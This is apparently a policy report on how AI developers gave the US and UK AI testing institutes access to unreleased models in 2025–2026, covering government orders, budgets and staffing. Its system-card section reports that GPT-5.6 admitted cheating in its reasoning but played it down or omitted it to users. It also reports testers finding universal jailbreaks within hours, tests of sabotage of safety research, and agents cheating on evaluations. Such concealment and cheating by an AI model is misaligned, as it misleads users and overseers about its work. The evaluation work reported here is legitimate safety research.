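A week after Trump signed Order 14409, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public assessments while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. One of the officials behind the directive was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

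Congress began to object within weeks. On 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He supported a role for the NSA but argued that NIST's testers had become a trusted resource for leading developers and that open findings helped the wider research community.

One exception to the halt came in July, when CAISI and UK AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in their tests. Khanna, who quotes that finding, also cites reports that CAISI had dropped results on propaganda and censorship from its latest evaluations of Chinese models, although the administration, in its own AI Action Plan, had told CAISI to study both. One possible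 reason for the exception is that a report on a Chinese model exposes no American company's secrets.

Published results fell because officials ordered the halt, not because developers cooperated less. The halt could still affect what developers share. Giving deep access is now less risky for a company that feared an embarrassing report. But a company that wanted an independent endorsement can no longer count on the government to publish one, though it can still quote the testers itself, as Anthropic did three weeks later.

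### How the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, the day of the Journal's report. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

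Three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order relied on export controls, the laws that restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish it.

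The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. In the company's own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. The government has not published its reasoning, so this is only Anthropic's side.

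CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order but seems to have had little influence on the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre as "only peripherally involved". It attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Transformer also reports that CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and that the centre's director later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials.

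The government therefore bypassed CAISI when it decided to act, but still involved it in the testing. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the safeguards in place at launch and the improved ones that followed, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders had only Anthropic's account because CAISI was under instructions not to publish, and a company is much less likely to pass on a finding that its safeguards are weak.

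The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small automated system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

Anthropic had opened its model to government testers before launch and still lost the model for eighteen days. It then offered to share more, though a developer might conclude that cooperation gives little protection when the testers do not make the decisions. Anthropic promised "expanded early access" to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. It also promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators and to provide computing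 power for their tests.

If Anthropic keeps these promises, it would share in more depth and earlier. They are limited evidence because the company announced them on the day the government lifted the controls. They also refer to "designated government partners", which could mean CAISI, the NSA or several agencies. A developer can respond to political trouble by sharing more with the government but no more with the institute.

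### The delay to GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, Cairncross's and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. The company had been showing the model to the government for about a month. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The day before the report, Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

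OpenAI complied on 26 June, saying it was delaying the full launch at the government's request, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6*. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies got the model at first. OpenAI still objected to the process, writing that such restrictions should not become "the long-term default". It said it cooperated because this was "the strongest path to broader availability", a commercial motive for accepting political pressure.

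CAISI had a clearer role this time. It ran additional tests before the government cleared the model for wide release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would launch the model publicly two days later. Transformer nonetheless describes CAISI as peripheral to the decisions to delay and approve the model. The two accounts are compatible if CAISI supplied the test results and White House officials decided what to do with them.

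Transformer adds that the technical reports on GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* includes sections on UK AISI's evaluations. The absence of CAISI's findings is weak evidence that developers gave CAISI less access, because the instruction not to publish may have kept them out of the reports, and some of its work on GPT-5.6 came after the limited release.

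In a letter of 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026), five Democratic senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They asked which agencies decide on restrictions, what part CAISI plays, and how a company could present its own technical evidence or appeal. They worried that developers who could not predict the government's behaviour would plan around the uncertainty, perhaps by delaying products or moving resources away from frontier work. That uncertainty came from officials' power to restrict a model at short notice, and a more secure legal basis for CAISI would not by itself have removed it.

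### A framework that only participants can read

On the day of the senators' letter, a White House official said the administration had completed the voluntary framework that Order 14409 required. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework should set out how the government protects confidential information and intellectual property while it has a model, and which "trusted partners" also get early access.

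The order did not classify the framework, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House decided to show it only to participating companies. The White House went over the contents with companies, including Nvidia, at staff-level meetings on 4 August. Other developers and allied governments had to guess what the framework contained. The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. According to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026), a White House official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September.

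Secrecy may suit the developers that helped shape the framework, since they know what officials may do with their models. A smaller company does not know the terms when it decides whether to approach the government. Transformer cites reports that CAISI will play a "crucial" role in the process, but outsiders also cannot check whether that means running the tests, advising the NSA or something less.

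### The White House accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The one-page document sets out four levels of checks on the companies, among them review by evaluators from outside and supervision by an independent board (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies' compliance, according to ABC News.

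The accord's signatories overlap only partly with CAISI's partners. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but are not among the five developers with announced testing agreements. If private auditors can meet the accord's requirement for outside evaluation, a developer could claim independent scrutiny without giving any government body a model. The threat of regulation remains, since the accord refers to future "laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

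### CAISI since October and the cryptography dispute

By November, CAISI had an acting director and an informal reporting line to the White House, and its research was still not being published. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre from the Associated Press, according to an AP report carried by ABC News, and pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks by the president's council of science advisers. OpenAI had earlier asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. How the five developers have responded to the new reporting line is not public.

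The most recent contacts between developers and the government concern cryptography. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), dated 5 December, announced no pause. It said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks.

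The companies volunteered highly sensitive information, but it concerned weaknesses in encryption that others had designed, which are much less awkward to disclose than a flaw in one's own product. NIST, CAISI's parent, has an obvious interest in the subject because it sets encryption standards for civilian agencies, yet the reported request came from the NSA. This fits the pattern of the summer, in which developers dealt with whichever part of the government could affect their plans.

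### Why access widened while the legal basis stayed weak

A jump in models' hacking ability explains much of the timing. Anthropic announced an earlier Mythos model in April 2026, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* traces Order 14409 to it. Federal agencies scrambled to get access. The three new agreements followed within weeks, and a source told Axios that officials intervened over GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" capability. But the jump mainly explains why the government wanted more access. Developers still had to agree, and two of them had been sharing models since 2024.

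Political pressure could explain some of that agreement. Gizmodo reports that earlier in 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A company that sells to the government, or fears its hostility, may share models to stay on good terms. Anthropic's offers at the end of June and OpenAI's acceptance of a limited launch that it openly disliked both fit this explanation.

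Fear of compulsion is closely related to fear of official displeasure, but it concerns new legal duties. The reports about pre-clearance gave Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI a reason to show that voluntary testing worked, though the companies must have been negotiating before then. Order 14409 then ruled out mandatory licensing under its own terms, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to take two models off the market. The shadow of hierarchy thus came from other officials' powers, and CAISI could benefit from that threat without having any power to compel developers itself.

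Neither kind of pressure explains 2025 very well. The new administration had dropped the reporting requirement and was promising lighter regulation, so the institute's security and the threat of federal regulation both weakened in the same week. OpenAI and Anthropic kept cooperating anyway. They may have been thinking of the binding rules that the European Union and California were preparing, but a simpler reason is that the tests were useful, since CAISI found flaws in OpenAI's product that the company wanted to fix.

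Other commercial advantages appeared later. Anthropic could quote a favourable judgement when it relaunched Fable 5, and the companies closest to the government were able to comment on the draft framework. In June, OpenAI urged the government to strengthen CAISI. This counts against the idea that developers prefer a weak tester because they fear a permanent one, though a company can make such a request to prevent something stricter.

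The most plausible account combines these explanations: two developers kept sharing through 2025 because they found it useful, and the jump in hacking ability, along with the government's reaction to it, probably brought in more companies and offers of deeper access in 2026. The dates alone cannot establish how much each contributed, because the pre-clearance reports, the new agreements, Order 14409, the publication halt and the action against Anthropic all fell within six weeks. These events affected every American developer at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

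The record also does not show how much the same developers would have shared with a more legally secure body, which is the comparison that matters most for legal fragility. Sharing can rise and still be lower than it would have been under a statute. A small loss would be hardest to detect in the timing and depth of access, because almost all the public information on those comes from the developers. If one developer had quietly begun to send its models a week later, or to withhold the version without safeguards, the list of five partners would be the same.

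## Developer access to the UK institute, which has no statute

UK AISI has operated under a minister's decision since November 2023, but the access developers give it has changed a great deal. In the institute's first months, most leading companies reportedly gave it no unreleased models. By July 2026, OpenAI was letting the institute's testers read the reasoning of a new model and of the automated system that monitors it. In September, Anthropic withheld a model from the institute, apparently at the White House's request.

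### Promises and access in 2023 and 2024

The first promise of access came in June 2023, before the institute existed, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to new models (Morrison, *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*). When Sunak launched the institute that November, the government said this put the earlier Taskforce "on a permanent footing" (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*), but no law made it permanent. The companies' commitment at Bletchley was just as loose, since they only recognised the importance of working with governments on tests.

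In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had not followed through. Anthropic had released Claude 3 without giving the institute time to test it first. OpenAI and Meta were about to release their next models, and four people close to the matter said neither had given the institute access. Only Google DeepMind had shared a model before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

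People at the institute and at one developer reportedly disputed the story in private, saying that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing but that they could not give details about unreleased models. This account is hearsay, and the institute's publications neither confirm nor refute it. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, its first published results came from an April 2024 exercise on models that were already public. The institute could have been testing other models without announcing it.

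Clark and Clegg objected to the practical difficulty of early testing and to repeating it in several countries. A statute would have solved neither problem, and neither of them mentioned the institute's legal basis. Clark's remark fits the idea that the work of setting up testing discourages sharing, but that work would have been about the same for a body that was certain to last.

Access then improved without any new law. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that by November 2024 the institute had tested 16 models in a year, including one from OpenAI. Some of these may already have been public, but the institute had by then tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and OpenAI's o1 followed in December. Officials told Hersey that companies came forward because the institute was "world leading". They also expected that the legislation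 promised by ministers would make it easier to work with more companies, so they did not regard the voluntary arrangement as sufficient.

### The new name in February 2025

The change from "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name is a modest test of legal fragility, because a minister altered the institute's remit by announcement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes a shift from broad AI safety to narrower national security concerns.

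The AI Security Institute's current research is wider than that description suggests. It lists work on cyberattacks, whether models behave as intended, how to control them if they do not, and how they might sway people's views. It has clearly dropped bias, but developers would be unlikely to object to losing government reports on that subject.

Known participation did not fall after the change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had shared models before it and continued to do so. In September 2025 OpenAI said the British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the biological-misuse safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic reported the same month that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with data from its classifiers,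 and that it had changed its defences in response to their findings.

The institute also kept publishing, releasing a *Frontier AI Trends Report* and, in April 2026, its own evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability alarmed governments that spring (McCann, 2026, *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*). A month later it reported that a newer version had completed both of the institute's cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. Shah (2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*) reports that no model had previously completed the second.

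None of this shows that the renaming helped. Models became more dangerous over the same period, which gave companies more reason to want expert testing. The renaming also caused little disruption, since the institute stayed in the same department and kept its partners. It is harder to judge how many developers give the institute access than how extensive that access is, because ministers have declined to say whether it gets early access to models from companies such as Meta and xAI.

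### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In August 2025, 60 MPs and peers from several parties accused Google DeepMind, the one company that Politico had credited with sharing in 2024, of breaking a promise. They did so in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers had promised to be open about how they assess their models' risks and what part outsiders, including governments, play in the assessment. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its first safety document on the model only weeks later.

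The company told *TIME* that it was honouring its commitments. It said that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". The statement did not make clear whether the institute checked the model before its March release. It would also be true if the institute had checked the model in April, too late to change what the public first received.

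The letter was mainly about disclosure, so it is weak evidence that the institute lacked access, but it does show how little Parliament can learn about a voluntary arrangement. Rost points out that nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses to share a model.

### What the 2026 system cards reveal

The best evidence on the depth of access comes from system cards, the technical reports that developers publish with new models. The partial record below also draws on press reports and the companies' statements.

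| Model | Release | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | None before release, according to Politico |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | Before release, jointly with the US institute |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | Before release, jointly with the US institute |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Tested, but timing unclear |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Before release |
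| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected partners | Tested that month, and a newer version in May |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Before release, including a version with reduced refusals |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Before release |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Before release, including its full reasoning and details of its safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | August or September 2026 | Before release |
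| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026, to selected US organisations | None before release |

OpenAI gave the institute more access to GPT-5.6, its summer model, than to GPT-5.5, its spring model. For GPT-5.5, the institute received the launch version and another that refused fewer requests for help with hacking. For GPT-5.6, it could also read the model's full chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers (OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026)).

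The testers found that GPT-5.6 often acknowledged in its reasoning that it was cheating, but played this down or left it out in messages to the user. Without access to the reasoning, they would have found such behaviour much harder to detect. They also tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed case of it doing so unprompted. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the model succeeded in seven of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5.

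The institute also examined the safeguards on both models. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many forbidden requests. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not check whether the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration fault.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the testers the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of its safety monitor and live feedback from its classifiers. The testers found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported technique before the launch, though the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones. The findings therefore changed the product, but OpenAI alone decided when it was safe enough to release.

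### Comparing the two institutes' findings

Transformer claims that recent system cards list vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI, and this is true of the GPT-5.6 card. The card has sections on UK AISI's work on hacking, alignment, monitoring and safeguards. It also has sections on four private or non-profit evaluators, but none on CAISI. CAISI tested the model too, so its absence from the card does not mean it lacked access.

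The GPT-5.5 card allows a fairer comparison, because both institutes tested that model and the White House had not yet halted CAISI's publications.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Versions received | Launch version, and versions with reduced refusals for biology and hacking | Launch version, and a version with reduced refusals for hacking |
| Subjects in the card | Biology and hacking | Hacking and safeguards |
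| Main findings on capability | No broad increase in dangerous biological ability; better hacking scores than earlier GPT models, but only a marginal gain when experts probed it | Highest score yet on expert hacking tasks, within the margin of error; one success in ten on the simulated company network |
| Weaknesses found in safeguards | None reported | A universal jailbreak |

OpenAI thus gave the two institutes very similar access in the spring of 2026. The US institute also tested biology, with help from other government agencies. OpenAI's card doesn't mention biology in its account of the UK institute's work, though that account may be incomplete.

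The publication halt probably explains only part of the gap that opened in the summer. CAISI's entries for GPT-5.5 already covered capability and not safeguards. The halt also applied to the centre's own assessments, and Anthropic still quoted CAISI's favourable verdict on Fable 5 at the end of June. OpenAI could perhaps have described the centre's work on GPT-5.6 too, unless the findings were classified or came too late for the card. CAISI has found weaknesses before, including the two flaws in ChatGPT agent that OpenAI disclosed in 2025. The cards are good evidence that British findings reach the public more often, but they do little to show that developers trust the British institute more.

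### Mythos 5.1 and the White House's request

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving UK AISI access first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, but it had also missed Claude 3. Withholding access was still a sharp break with two years of practice. British officials told the *Financial Times* they feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

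For testers, the public version of the same model, Fable 5.1, was a poor substitute because Anthropic had again given it extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

Anthropic did not explain its decision at the time. Its launch announcement limited the model to American organisations, but as Ticong notes, the company had restricted Mythos 5 similarly and still let the institute test it. A likelier explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a British official confirmed the report. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first, and explained the policy by saying, "Because they're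 American companies". Anthropic's pause of some outside cyber evaluations after a testing incident in July may also have contributed.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports two refusals by Anthropic within a month, although other reports name only Mythos 5.1. On 11 October, *The Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again share models with Britain before release (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

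The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had reportedly lobbied for the change. Narayan was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement would last. Narayan told Bloomberg that a country that relies on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

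This is the clearest loss of access in the institute's history, but the institute's weak legal basis does not explain it. That basis was the same in June, when the institute tested Mythos 5, as in September, when it did not get to test Mythos 5.1. The US government's position had changed in between. An act of Parliament that merely established the institute would have given Anthropic no reason to refuse the White House. A British power to compel access might have given it one, but Anthropic would then have faced conflicting demands from two governments and could have responded by not offering the model in Britain.

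### Why developers shared without a legal duty

The UK institute's technical skill is probably the main reason developers give it access. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The institute's testers still found new ones within hours. Unlike real attackers, they could see how the safeguards worked, but testers with this skill are still useful to a company that wants to fix its product.

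The institute's links to the security agencies give it knowledge that most private testers lack. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in 2025. Transformer also points to the institute's partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on defending their systems. By sharing a model with the institute, a developer can reach the officials who would have to deal with an attack.

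The institute has also had steady political support. A Conservative government created it and a Labour one kept it, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, serves as the Prime Minister's AI adviser. A company could reasonably expect its contacts to remain in place after an election. But these ties depend on particular people, and a new prime minister could choose another adviser without closing or renaming the institute.

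The institute does not license models. A bad result can embarrass a developer or prompt other officials to act, but the institute cannot use it to stop a launch. Rost gives UK AISI the lowest possible rating, "failing", for its ability to correct or halt AI systems, partly because developers can withdraw at any time. The same weakness may make developers more willing to show the institute their models' faults. In June 2026 the US government restricted two companies' models, which suggests why a tester without that power could seem safer to American developers.

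The promised British law is a less convincing explanation. It may have encouraged companies to cooperate in 2024, but no bill had passed by early 2026, and OpenAI gave the institute deeper access after that.

OpenAI's treatment of private testers suggests that legal status matters less than any of these factors. Four private organisations tested GPT-5.6's safeguards for over a month with nearly the same inside access as UK AISI. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received a version of the model with its guardrails removed. None of these groups has a statute or any public authority. They are less independent than a government body, because a developer can choose them, bind them by contract and drop them later. Even so, a developer evidently does not need a tester to be a permanent public institution before sharing sensitive material with it. UK AISI's larger budget and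 staff may also explain more of its lead over CAISI than the way it was set up.

### How much strain the arrangement can bear

Rost is more pessimistic about the institute's future. The paper rates six systems for governing AI on a four-point scale, from strong to failing, and gives UK AISI a "strained" rating for institutional resilience, its ability to keep functioning under stress. The institute has no legislative basis, politicians changed its scope within 15 months, and nothing would replace it if it lost their support.

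Rost acknowledges that the rating is one analyst's judgement, and it concerns the institute's ability to withstand shocks, not how much developers share. It is also hard to attribute the rating to the missing statute, because the US Food and Drug Administration's system for regulating AI medical devices has decades of law behind it and gets the same "strained" rating in the paper, partly because of staff cuts of about 15 per cent. The EU's AI Act is rated higher, at "adequate", although most of the bodies it relies on were not yet operating.

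Later events have supported part of Rost's argument. Anthropic's refusal in September confirmed that a developer could withdraw access without breaking any law, and the public learned of it through the press. But the institute regained permission to test within about six weeks, after a minister raised the matter with the US government. This shows some resilience, but it depends on a minister's time and American goodwill.

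Rost identifies one safeguard that would outlast the institute, which is Inspect, the software it has published and uses to run many of its tests. Other governments and researchers could continue using Inspect if a minister closed the institute, but they would still have to persuade developers to give them unreleased models to test.

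## Staff, leadership and money in the two institutes

Inspect is software, so it would outlast UK AISI, but much of what evaluators know is not written down. Both institutes have kept enough experienced people to continue testing frontier models through changes of government, name and leadership. The American institute has had more difficulty. It lost two directors within about three months in 2026 and has about a sixth of the British institute's money.

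### What evaluation expertise consists of

Evaluators keep many of their test questions secret because developers train models on text from the internet. A published question may end up in the training data, and a model can then answer it from memory. When a tester leaves, the institute keeps the questions but may have no one left who remembers why a biologist thought one step was the hard one, or which wrong answers would still help an attacker. The questions also stop being useful once every new model answers them correctly.

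A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the tester didn't bring out what it can do. Testers try to get a model's best performance by rewording instructions, giving it tools, letting it work for longer and repeating the attempt, which evaluators call elicitation. If a model succeeds at a cyberattack one time in ten, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure, while a tester who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of seeing at least one success. Scores can also be too high because an AI agent cheated in the test, a problem discussed in a post on the research blog on NIST's page for the US centre. A model may, for instance, find a published solution instead of working one out, and someone has to read the logs closely to notice.

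Weapons-related tests often require security clearances. The background checks usually take months, and the United States generally clears only its own citizens, which rules out many AI researchers.

Developers also come to trust particular testers. A company's engineers learn who will report a flaw privately before writing it up, and testers learn whom to call when a version has a fault. The version OpenAI sent UK AISI for its final check of GPT-5.5's safeguards had one. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls technical staff the British institute's "most critical asset".

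### Changes at the top of the US institute

Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in early February 2025, about two weeks after Trump revoked the Biden order. She had come from the Biden White House, so the election is enough to explain her departure. She later joined Anthropic, one of the two developers whose models her staff had tested.

The staff faced a more serious threat that month, when Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, mostly recent recruits with little protection against dismissal. The institute was little more than a year old, so many of its staff were probably in that group. NIST reportedly dismissed fewer than 100 people that spring, and there is no public count of how many, if any, worked for the institute. The institute's lack of a statute had little to do with the threat, since NIST has had a statute since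 1901 and recruits elsewhere in the agency were just as exposed.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, but he was out after four days. The department said it changed its mind while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, *The Washington Post* reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The accounts are compatible, but only the *Post*'s explains why the department changed its mind so late. Burns's past at OpenAI does not seem to have been the problem, since the centre's head of AI safety had worked there too.

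The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Less than two weeks after Mitchell's article, Axios quoted Fall as director in its report on the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The negotiations probably continued throughout the upheaval. If so, the loss of a director did not stop three companies from signing, although it could have affected terms the government has not published.

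Fall resigned in July, after less than three months, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. Fall has not publicly explained his resignation. He went to CSIS, a Washington think tank, rather than to a developer. CSIS (2026) announced in October that he had joined as a vice president.

The centre's reporting lines had meanwhile become unclear. Reuters, citing The Information, reports that in about April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to them. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also leads the new Super Intelligence Force, which advises on the government's AI strategy, according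 to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. A developer with a question about its agreement might reasonably wonder which official's answer would still apply in six months.

If that report is right, Cairncross was already helping to run the centre when he took part in halting its publications in June. The halt would then have come partly from one of the centre's own managers, not just from an outside office overruling it.

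At least one senior specialist, Paul Christiano, stayed through all of this. He once led alignment work at OpenAI and became the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. He still held the post in summer 2026, according to Transformer, which also says the centre is widely thought to have "some of the strongest technical talent in Washington". ABC News mentions departures but does not say how many people left or what they did.

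CAISI also kept testing models in the months around Fall's brief tenure. It worked on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June. The centre therefore still had enough skill to do the work, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the work got worse, because the publication halt removed most of the reports they would use to judge it.

### The American budget, year by year

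Congress provided $10 million for the US institute in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Roll Call describes the 2026 sum as "up to" $10 million. The institute also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which funds technology projects across the federal government. Transformer reports that the loan is split over two years.

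| US fiscal year (October to September) | Appropriation | Technology Modernization Fund loan | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | None reported | |
| 2025 | $10 million | None reported | |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | About $5 million | |
| 2027 | $10 million a year, as ABC News reported in November 2026 | Probably about $5 million | $20 million in the bill to codify the centre; its sponsor thinks $100 million closer to the need |

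The appropriation stayed flat while the number of companies with public agreements rose from two to five and testing expanded into classified settings. Assuming one specialist costs $300,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for only 33 specialists, with almost nothing left for computing.

The loan helps, but it is poorly suited to funding a permanent team because it runs for only two years and agencies normally have to repay at least part of what they borrow from the fund. A specialist considering leaving a company for the government would want to know who will pay their salary in the third year.

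### Comparing money and headcount

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at an assumed exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound. How this compares with CAISI depends on what counts as CAISI's budget. The figures below are for 2026, although the British financial year starts in April.

| What the comparison counts | UK AISI | CAISI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
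| CAISI's appropriation and half its loan | $88 million | $15 million | 5.9 |
| CAISI's appropriation alone | $88 million | $10 million | 8.8 |
| As in the first row, but without £15 million for British research grants | $68 million | $15 million | 4.5 |

Transformer's ratio of "almost six times" matches the first row. The Associated Press article carried by ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, close to the second row. The two figures differ mainly in whether the loan is counted.

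The third row matters because UK AISI funds outside researchers as well as its own. It says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants but does not say how much of that comes from a single year's budget. Subtracting the whole sum probably understates the gap between the institutes, but UK AISI still has over four times as much money as CAISI. Both institutes also have support that their budgets do not include. UK AISI has priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, and CAISI can draw on evaluators from other agencies.

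Headcount is harder to compare because the British institute reports "100+ technical staff" and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. Transformer reports that the institute has more than three times CAISI's staff but gives neither number. If that ratio is based on 100 British technical staff, CAISI has at most 33 people. If it is based on a total British staff of, say, 200, CAISI could have up to 66. If CAISI has 33 people, moving three officials to the White House would remove about a tenth of its staff and probably a larger share of its experience.

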